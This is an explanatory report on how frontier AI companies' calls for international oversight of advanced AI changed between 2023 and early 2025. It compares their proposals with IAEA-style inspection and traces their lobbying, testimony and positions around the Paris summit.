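# How frontier AI companies moved away from calls for international oversight in 2025

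## What is meant by international oversight, and what changed in 2025?

In May 2023 OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, proposed a plan to govern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced projects would probably one day have to answer to an international authority that can "inspect systems, require audits" and restrict how developers deploy their models. In March 2025, when the US government was seeking advice on its AI strategy, Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, instead asked for a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and the private sector that would help the United States stay ahead of China.

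These two texts alone prove little. Altman and his co-founders were writing about systems that did not yet exist, and they wanted no licences or audits for companies working below a high capability threshold. Lehane was writing to one government about its next set of policies. Whether OpenAI and the other frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models) retreated in 2025 depends on what counts as international oversight and how much of it each had endorsed before.

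### Five steps of oversight

International oversight is the supervision of AI developers by a body that several states set up. One reason for it is that AI products and their accidents cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may therefore fail to protect people even inside the country that passes it. They added that because fast AI development gives a state an advantage, it has a reason to regulate too little unless its rivals are bound as well. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so the argument was familiar inside both companies.

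Ho and colleagues listed eight jobs that an international body might do, among them building scientific consensus, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling the inputs to AI, such as chips. Their list predates the national institutes for testing AI models, which governments began to found a few months later. With those institutes included, the possibilities run from weak to strong in five steps:

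1. Shared technical standards. Governments, companies and standards bodies agree on how to test a model, protect it from theft or report an accident. Adoption is usually voluntary.
2. Cooperation among national testing institutes. Each institute belongs to one government, and the institutes exchange methods and results or test models together.
3. A standing intergovernmental forum or scientific panel. States meet regularly, or appoint experts to report on what AI can do and what could go wrong. The body can advise and embarrass, but it cannot compel.
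4. An agency that can inspect. Outside officials have the right to demand access to a developer's systems, computers or records and to check them against agreed rules.
5. An agency that can also limit or slow development. It might cap the computing power in a training run, refuse permission for a release, or hold the growth of AI capability to an agreed rate.

The biggest difference is between a forum and an agency that can inspect companies. A company can take part in standards work, joint testing and expert panels and still make every decision about its models, and it can usually leave when it likes. Inspection requires states to sign a treaty and then change their laws so that foreign or international officials may enter a private firm. Power to limit development also requires a rule for when to use it, and there is no agreed measure of "too capable" or "too fast".

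The testing institutes are easy to mistake for international bodies because they work together so much. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024)

One paper describes AI safety institutes as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". Because they are domestic, each institute answers to one government, which can rename it, redirect it or close it.

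OpenAI's 2023 proposal reached the top of the scale because it also raised the possibility of a yearly limit on how fast frontier capability could grow. A higher place on the scale means more power over developers, but not necessarily more usefulness. A modest forum that includes the US and China might reduce danger more than a strict inspectorate that neither joins. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", but allowed that rival powers might share an interest in safe systems.

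Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips or AI models abroad, fall outside the definition. Ho and colleagues counted the US, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chip sales to China as a way of controlling inputs, and several states coordinate them. But those states aim the controls at a rival and do not place their own developers under a joint body. The distinction matters when reading company documents from 2025, because Lehane made many proposals about foreign countries, but most concerned which of them should be able to buy American AI.

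### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The usual model for an inspecting agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an independent organisation in Vienna founded in 1957. According to the US Department of Energy, its statute commits it to spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy. The statute also lets it run safeguards, which are checks that a state is not diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement. The state declares what nuclear material it has, how much, where and for what purpose, and the IAEA verifies the declaration through on-site inspections and continuing monitoring. Inspectors also seal material and critical equipment, and in 2021 the IAEA verified about 27,900 seals. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities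 in 2019*, inspectors spent more than 13,000 days in the field that year, and for some visits they could get in within 24 hours, or even two hours.

Altman and his co-founders chose the comparison because nuclear energy was a familiar example of a technology with large benefits that might also threaten human survival. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make an AI version workable, much as inspectors track uranium. In July 2026 Altman also cited states' creation of the IAEA during the Cold War as proof that rivals can cooperate, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026).

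The IAEA is a weaker precedent for AI oversight than it sounds. It checks what states declare but doesn't limit how many reactors they build, so an agency that could slow AI development would need powers the IAEA lacks. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) accept safeguards only under voluntary offers that cover selected facilities. Two of those five lead the world in AI, so a system copied from the nuclear one would put its heaviest duties on countries with no frontier developer to inspect.

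### The companies and the summits

OpenAI is the best known of the six companies at issue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Google owns the research lab Google DeepMind and makes Gemini. Microsoft was an early and very large investor in OpenAI and also builds its own models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models for anyone to download, and Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok. The companies' interests differ. A company that sells cloud computing around the world has more to lose from export controls than one that mostly sells access to a model, and a company that gives its models away cannot easily promise an inspector that it will withdraw them later.

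Governments had meanwhile begun a series of summits on AI. The UK hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and the UK led the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France held the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summits produced declarations and voluntary promises, but none created an agency with power over developers. Bletchley had focused on safety, while DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described Paris as almost entirely about competition. The US and the UK did not sign the Paris summit's final statement.

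### Washington in early 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave three senior advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan for achieving this. He also told them to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. Trump's order has no provision on treaties or international bodies.

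Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it. Lehane judged its reasoning to be "at best on par with several US models", but he took its release as evidence that the US lead was narrow and shrinking, and argued for winning the race. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compared the main comments on the Action Plan and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them. A narrow lead is a reason for the US not to slow down alone, but it is equally a reason to seek an agreement that includes China.

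The administration gathered those comments through a standard procedure, in which a US agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may reply before the deadline. Officials read the replies but need not follow them. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) appeared there on 6 February on behalf of the White House science office. Each person or organisation could send one reply of at most fifteen pages by 15 March, with a statement approving it for public release. The public archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 replies.

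Such comments are lobbying, and the administration had already announced that its goal was dominance. Companies had good reason to leave out whatever it would dislike, so a company's silence about a global agency is weak evidence that it had changed its mind. It is still some evidence, because the National Science Foundation had listed "international collaboration" among the subjects on which it wanted suggestions, and a company could have raised the idea there.

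Several companies used their replies to ask for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. American states can regulate AI where Congress has not acted, and Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year. He acknowledged that only an act of Congress could preempt them. Asking for preemption is not in itself a retreat from international oversight, because it concerns only which level of American government writes the rules. A company could consistently want both a single federal law and an international inspection agency. Lehane's proposed replacement for state law is stronger evidence of a retreat, since companies would gain relief from state rules on frontier model security by joining a voluntary federal scheme.

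The stronger proposals came back in 2026. In June, Anthropic argued for an option to slow or pause frontier development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*), and Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could enable a coordinated slowdown (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). Altman then proposed a US-led forum (Wright, *America First*, 2026). In September, Trump denounced international oversight at the United Nations (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026), and a day later Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for safeguards (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Trump did accept narrower arrangements. He agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026) and to a commitment with AI executives, which Görgen criticised for leaving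 audits to the companies' own boards (*The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026). In November, he again opposed global rules (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI proposes an international authority for superintelligence |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | South Korea and the UK lead the Seoul summit |
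| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the Paris summit; the US and the UK do not sign the final statement |
| February 2025 | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI submits its comment on the AI Action Plan |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
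| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 4 and 8 June 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki, call for the means to slow frontier development |
| 1 July 2026 | Altman proposes a US-led international forum |
| 22–23 September 2026 | Trump rejects international oversight at the UN; Altman and Amodei address the Security Council |
| Late September 2026 | The US and China agree on a channel for AI incidents; Trump and AI executives sign a "morally binding" commitment |
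| 19 November 2026 | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" of AI at a summit in Shenzhen |

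## What did the companies ask for in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 OpenAI went further than any other frontier AI company in describing an international authority over AI, but it proposed this only for certain systems and some way in the future. The chief executive of Google DeepMind held a similar view more tentatively. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta asked for much less, so the claim that "the companies" abandoned global oversight in 2025 is wrong about most of them.

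### The terms of OpenAI's proposal

In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

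The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power, and OpenAI gave no figure for either. An inspector can estimate computing power before a model exists, from the chips and electricity a developer is using, whereas somebody has to build and test a model to learn what it can do. But computing power becomes a worse guide to danger over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, so a fixed limit on computing power would let through steadily more capable models.

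Besides carrying out inspections and audits and limiting deployment, the authority could test whether developers met safety standards and set the level of security they had to maintain. The proposal limited these powers to existential risk, meaning threats to human survival, and left other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. It did not cover penalties, which states would belong, or what to do about a state that refused to join, and it did not mention China.

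OpenAI suggested the yearly limit on capability growth in a separate part of the proposal, as one of two examples of how the leading developers could coordinate. Major governments could set up a single project that existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit growth at the frontier to "a certain rate per year". The single project would have been more drastic, since it would have ended independent development at the frontier. Either arrangement was meant to keep development safe and give society time to adjust to the technology. OpenAI did not say how anyone would measure a year's growth in capability.

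OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" makes a hedged forecast that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA", but it does not ask any government to open negotiations. It is more definite about the order of events. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of what such an agency might one day require, individual countries could then put it into law, and the international body would come last. The post says only that companies "could" take the voluntary first step, and does not commit OpenAI to taking it.

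OpenAI exempted weaker systems, including open-source ones, because it judged the risks of existing AI to be similar to those of other internet technologies. It also worried that applying the same standards to everything would draw attention away from the dangerous systems. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, because the exemption covered everything the company was then selling.

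OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" considered and rejected the option of not building superintelligence. It argued that because costs were falling and the number of developers was growing, stopping development would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. It proposed an inspection agency to make continued development safer.

### Altman before the Senate

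Altman had already put the idea to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, six days before OpenAI published the proposal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Dick Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had proposed an international agency in *The Economist*, said he would like to see one but that the diplomacy was beyond him. Altman supported him. He said the US should act first but that "to be effective we do need something global", and he cited the IAEA as a precedent while acknowledging that the suggestion sounded naive.

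Altman's explanation of how this might work relied more on US power than the comparison with the IAEA implies. He thought the US could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors and the power the US has over the companies involved. Senator Lindsey Graham then objected that no arrangement would be right if it left out China. Altman answered that it did not "necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of controls had global effect. So within a week he had described both an authority that states would share and a set of rules that the US would write and others would follow. In 2024 he developed the second idea further than the first.

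Most of what he asked of the senators was domestic. Senator John Kennedy invited each witness to name the reforms they would make if they were in charge, and Altman listed three:

- a new agency to license any project above a certain scale of capability, with the power to take the licence away;
- safety standards with specific tests, for example of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
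- independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license such a broad technology, Sam Altman said he wanted licensing for systems approaching AGI, which he thought might be a long way off, and not for current models. He was still asking for more regulation than some others in the industry. Christina Montgomery, who testified for IBM, opposed a new agency and preferred to rely on existing regulators.

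The written version, Altman's (2023) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, is milder. He recommended that the government "consider" licensing or registration above a crucial threshold of capabilities. He also thought it important for policymakers to look at how to implement licensing globally, "including examining potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms and standard-setting". Neither statement commits him to inspection. Two years later, as Fortune (2025) reported, he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

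### Google DeepMind's four institutions and Hassabis's sequence

Google DeepMind's most detailed contribution was a July 2023 research paper in which Ho and colleagues grouped the possible functions of an international body into four model institutions. They did not argue that this grouping was the best one. They also did not speak for their employers, although they thanked Kent Walker, Google's senior policy executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for discussion and input.

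Ho and colleagues' Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess what AI can do and what might go wrong. It was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to governments on climate science. The comparison is imperfect because the IPCC has a mature science to summarise. Its most recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin and experts disagreed about the basics. Ho and colleagues feared that states would politicise such a commission, and thought smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

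An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance. The paper described a range of ways to check. States might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive body would examine whether each government had adopted and enforced the right rules, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. A still more intrusive option was to detect and inspect large data centres, which the paper compared in part to IAEA safeguards. It raised this option only as something "some observers have asked" about, and warned that agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

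They gave more thought than OpenAI did to why a state would join. Members could refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, as states close their airspace to flights from places without aviation certification. They could also make access to AI models or computing power depend on membership. Arms control between major powers would be much harder, because each side would worry that the other was cheating and that inspectors would take secrets home. Automated monitoring of large training runs might ease the worry about inspectors. But they noted that negotiators had often struggled to agree on verification for chemical weapons and had failed to do so for biological ones.

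The other two models would have no authority over developers. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and spread its benefits to countries the market serves poorly, as Gavi does with vaccines. It might also reward states that accept stricter rules with access to its technology, though it could spread dangerous capabilities too. An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power for joint technical work, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would need access to the companies' models, which they guard closely, and might draw safety researchers away from the labs building the most advanced systems.

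Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, combined several of these ideas in stages. In May 2023 he had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons (The Guardian, *The great debate*, 2023). That October, a week before the Bletchley summit, he told The Guardian that oversight could begin with a body like the IPCC (Milmo, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, 2023). In the longer extract in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he then suggested an equivalent of CERN for safety research and, "maybe" and "one day", an equivalent of the IAEA "which actually audits these things". He added that none of the existing models was directly applicable to AI.

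Hassabis described the final agency in less detail than OpenAI did, but he was more specific about the first step. He wanted governments to set up a scientific panel soon, whereas OpenAI would have started with voluntary measures by companies. He thought the systems of the time posed no such risk but that the next few generations might. He did not propose limiting the growth of capability.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

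Anthropic's most prominent international statement of 2023 made modest requests, though it could easily be mistaken for a call for a global agency. On 18 July, Jack Clark told the UN Security Council that the world could not leave AI to private companies and that "the governments of the world must come together". In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) asked governments to build up their own expertise and invest in better ways of testing AI systems. There were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier models, so officials could not check what companies told them. He mentioned plans in the European Union, China, the US and the UK that all depended on such tests.

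Clark did not propose an agency or inspections. He said that any failed approach to regulation would "start with grand policy ideas" that lacked effective measurement behind them. This is a serious objection both to OpenAI's agency and to the order of the steps it proposed, because an inspector with the right to enter a data centre but no reliable test for dangerous capability would not know what to look for.

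A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made three recommendations to the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked the US to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. He asked for a regime under which new models would have to pass safety tests during development and before release. He also asked for funding for the science of testing, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, in charge of the process. He thought this was urgent because he had concluded from Anthropic's study of biology that in two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing expertise for a large-scale biological attack.

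All of this was national policy. According to Tech Policy Press, two AI researchers who also testified at the hearing did propose international measures. Yoshua Bengio called for national and international rules and for secure laboratories under multilateral oversight, and Stuart Russell supported an international coordinating body. Amodei's prepared testimony and opening statement contain no such proposals.

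Amodei wanted stricter domestic rules than OpenAI did, though. Altman proposed exempting the models of the day, while Amodei wanted mandatory tests for all models and accepted that these might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which "may be a necessary outcome". A company's support for international oversight is therefore a bad guide to how much regulation it would accept.

Amodei's testimony also shows that competition with other countries was already part of Anthropic's case in 2023. He argued that giving up the technology would hand its power to adversaries who did not share American values. But he also argued that staying ahead was compatible with regulation, because if the US protected its supply chain, it would have enough "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead.

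The day after that hearing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety and best practice (Glenn, 2023, *The need for AGI regulation*). Governments are not members, so it does not count as international oversight.

Microsoft's main policy document of 2023, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (May 2023), supported national licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Brad Smith, the company's president, called for international coordination in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (June 2023). He wanted countries to connect their rules so that if one certified an AI system as safe, others would accept the result, and he pointed to civil aviation's common standards as an example. Such an arrangement would mean companies didn't have to satisfy each country separately, and it would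 require shared standards but no foreign inspectors. Ho and colleagues also listed an interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, among the sources for the idea of a joint safety research project, which would have no power over companies either.

Meta was the most sceptical of the five. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, set out the company's position in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), arguing that models anyone can download are safer because more people can examine them. He wanted American companies to work closely with their government and its allies, and did not ask for a global authority. Meta did join 15 other companies, including the others covered here, in the voluntary commitments of the Seoul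 summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a plan that would define intolerable risks and explain how it would avoid them, but no outside body had the right to check.

On the five steps, the companies' requests up to that summit compare as follows.

| Company | Highest step | What it backed | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5, an agency that can limit development | An authority with inspection and deployment limits, and possibly a yearly cap on capability growth | Only for systems above a high threshold, and only "eventually" |
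| Google DeepMind | 4, an agency that can inspect | A scientific panel first, then joint research, then audits | Audits "maybe" and "one day" |
| Anthropic | 1, shared standards, close to 2 | Government investment in common ways to test models | Mandatory tests would be national |
| Microsoft | 1, shared standards | Mutual recognition of safety certificates | Licensing would be national |
| Meta | 1, shared standards | Voluntary commitments made at Seoul | No outside verification |

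### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

OpenAI's position contrasts with its lobbying of the EU, the one large jurisdiction that was writing a comprehensive AI law. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties, including traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests to show that in 2022 OpenAI repeatedly argued against putting its general-purpose systems, such as the language model GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, in that class.

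Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper. OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also sought exceptions for certain uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions. Finally, it wanted to be able to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

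Much of what OpenAI asked for came about. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of "foundation models", large systems that others can adapt to many tasks, a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. It is harder to say how much OpenAI influenced the result, since Perrigo also reported that Microsoft and Google, both far larger, had lobbied for similar changes. Both wanted the heaviest duties to fall on whoever uses an AI for a risky purpose, which would usually be a customer.

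OpenAI replied that it had provided the overview at EU policymakers' request and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, and a spokesperson added that the company had backed the separate category for foundation models.

OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before it proposed an international authority, so the documents do not show the company saying one thing in public and the opposite in private at the same time. They are also consistent with the wording of the later proposal, which exempted systems of that generation. But Altman's remarks in May 2023 were closer in time to the proposal. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and then withdrew the warning. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now thought the white paper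 amounted to a request to let the company regulate itself. He said OpenAI had described its safety measures at length but refused when someone proposed making them a legal minimum.

The EU episode shows that OpenAI's support for oversight was already limited before 2025. The company resisted binding rules on the systems it was selling while supporting strong international rules for systems that nobody had built.

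### What had changed by the end of 2024

Altman himself revised the idea of international oversight in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a *Washington Post* article published on 25 July 2024. He presented the future as a choice between a US-led coalition of like-minded countries that would spread the technology's benefits and an authoritarian alternative, and wrote that there was no third option. He asked for better security against theft, much more computing and energy infrastructure, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new ways to set norms for how countries develop and use AI.

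In the last of these requests, Altman recalled that he had spoken of something like the IAEA for AI, "but that is just one potential model". One alternative was to link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and the UK were setting up, and to create a fund from which states that accepted democratic rules for AI could pay for computing capacity. Another model was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit that the US government established in 1998 to coordinate internet addresses. Neither could inspect a developer. The network of institutes is the second of the five steps, while the most ambitious version of what Altman had signed 14 months earlier is the fifth.

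He still left some role for China, writing that setting global norms would require engagement and continuing dialogue with it. He had also already raised American leadership with Durbin. But he no longer insisted that an outside authority would have to check the most powerful projects, including American ones. Lehane's proposals of March 2025 were closer to this article than to the 2023 text.

Less than a month later OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that had much in common with Altman's advice to the Senate. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter of 21 August 2024 to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it would slow innovation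 and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness, and that a single federal policy would also help the US to lead on global standards.

Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise any provision of his bill. He agreed that Congress should act, but it had not done so. Kwon's argument can be reconciled with the 2023 proposal, in which companies would take a voluntary first step and national governments would follow. But no comparable federal law was expected. The Senate bill that OpenAI was then supporting, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis for developing voluntary standards. By preferring that bill, OpenAI chose a scheme without the licences and compulsory audits that Altman had recommended.

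The other companies were split over SB 1047. Google and Meta opposed it. Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to it, said that California should probably pass it. Amodei had asked for changes in July. After Wiener made many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

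In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how much good AI could do. It described an international strategy that he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and denying or delaying its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the technology's benefits to a growing circle of countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's most serious adversaries would eventually find it better to cooperate than to compete.

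The entente is international, but like export controls it is not oversight. Its powers would be directed at the coalition's rivals, and Amodei did not give it a right to examine its own members' companies. He still supported regulating them by other means. In the same month, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months and called for companies to be required to publish and follow safety policies. But Amodei had talked about "breathing room" in his 2023 testimony, and he now wanted the coalition to use a lead to shape the world order, which is a bigger aim and gives it more reason to hurry.

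The offer to other countries resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative, but with a different condition for access. Ho and colleagues imagined states gaining access to advanced AI if they agreed to regulate it more strictly or to restrict its military use, whereas Amodei's version would give them access for backing the coalition. He likened the arrangement to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Amodei left out the international agency that Eisenhower's original speech had also proposed, which became the IAEA.

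## What did the companies say around the Paris summit of February 2025?

In the four weeks before the Paris summit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each argued that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI used the argument to call for lighter regulation, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, used it to call for tighter export controls. Google cited it when introducing new principles that no longer ruled out work on weapons. None of the three proposed an agreement with China or an agency that could inspect developers.

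### Three arguments for democratic leadership

OpenAI published *AI in America* (2025) on 13 January, in the final week of Joe Biden's administration (GZERO Media, 2025) and a week before DeepSeek released R1. In the foreword, Lehane compared AI with the car. He wrote that Britain had some of the earliest cars, but the Red Flag Act of 1865 limited them to four miles an hour and required someone with a flag to walk ahead of each one. The US, in his account, built roads and ended up with the industry. OpenAI called AI a race that "America can and must win". It warned that $175 billion in global funds waiting to be invested would go to projects backed by China if the US did not attract it.

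OpenAI also asked the federal government to develop alternatives to a "growing patchwork of state and international regulations". One alternative was a US-led coalition of countries that would work towards shared safety standards, the first of the five steps of oversight. OpenAI wanted Washington to make sure, "on behalf of the US private sector", that other nations and international bodies respected American standards. In 2023 Altman and his co-founders had described an international body that would set terms for companies like theirs, but now OpenAI wanted the US government to represent those companies to international bodies. The blueprint also proposed relief from state rules for companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme, which Lehane proposed again in March.

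Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January, after R1 had set off a fall of about 17% in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. He argued that R1 made US export controls on chips more important, though many people took a cheap Chinese model's success as a sign that the controls had failed. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, roughly as the trend predicted. He wrote that companies spend such savings on smarter models, so they keep needing more chips.

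Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. He reasoned that a country can smuggle in a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred times that, so well-enforced export controls could still determine whether China built such AI. If China succeeded, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

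Negotiation plays no part in Amodei's argument. An agreement between the US and China would matter most in a bipolar world, which he treated only as an outcome to prevent. He also left out his 2023 argument that a secure lead would allow strict rules at home. An essay on export controls need not cover everything, and he added in a footnote that people in China should share in AI's benefits and that the goal was to prevent military dominance. But the essay gave no sign that Anthropic wanted its own industry regulated.

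On 4 February Google dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. EFF, a digital rights group, reported that Google had also deleted pledges not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm or technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises. In the post, *Responsible AI*, Google described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that democracies should lead it. Google still promised to respect international law and human rights, but it would now judge each project by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, instead of ruling out some kinds of project.

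Google had set this limit for itself and could lift it alone, so the change does not directly affect international oversight. But it shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise of the kind made at the summits. Google continued other safety work, and in the same post it announced a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, with a new section on AI that deliberately undermines human control.

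### The summit, Vance's speech and the declaration

After Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the French called their event the AI Action Summit. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised "tangible action" and a shift "from science fiction to reality". They had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, which must have taken longer than the three weeks Trump had been in office, so the broader agenda was probably not a response to him. France did not oppose regulation as such. Justin Vaïsse, who directs the Paris Peace Forum, told GZERO Media (2025) that "we certainly have a right to regulate". But President Emmanuel Macron told French regional newspapers that he saw a risk in Europe giving itself "too many rules" (Cyprus Mail, *Paris AI summit draws world leaders and CEOs eager for lighter regulation*, 2025).

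US Vice President JD Vance was much blunter in a speech on 11 February, after which he left. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Reuters quoted him as saying. His subject was "AI opportunity". He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, be free of ideological bias and benefit workers. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and said his administration would not let foreign governments put more pressure on American technology companies. Buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, he said, "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW quoted him.

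According to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), Vance asked for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. He also said that the people most eager for safety regulation were often those who already had an advantage in the market, and that governments should ask who would benefit from such rules. He named no company, but the description fits OpenAI in 2023 fairly well. An executive who again asked for a licensing agency after this speech would have confirmed Vance's suspicion.

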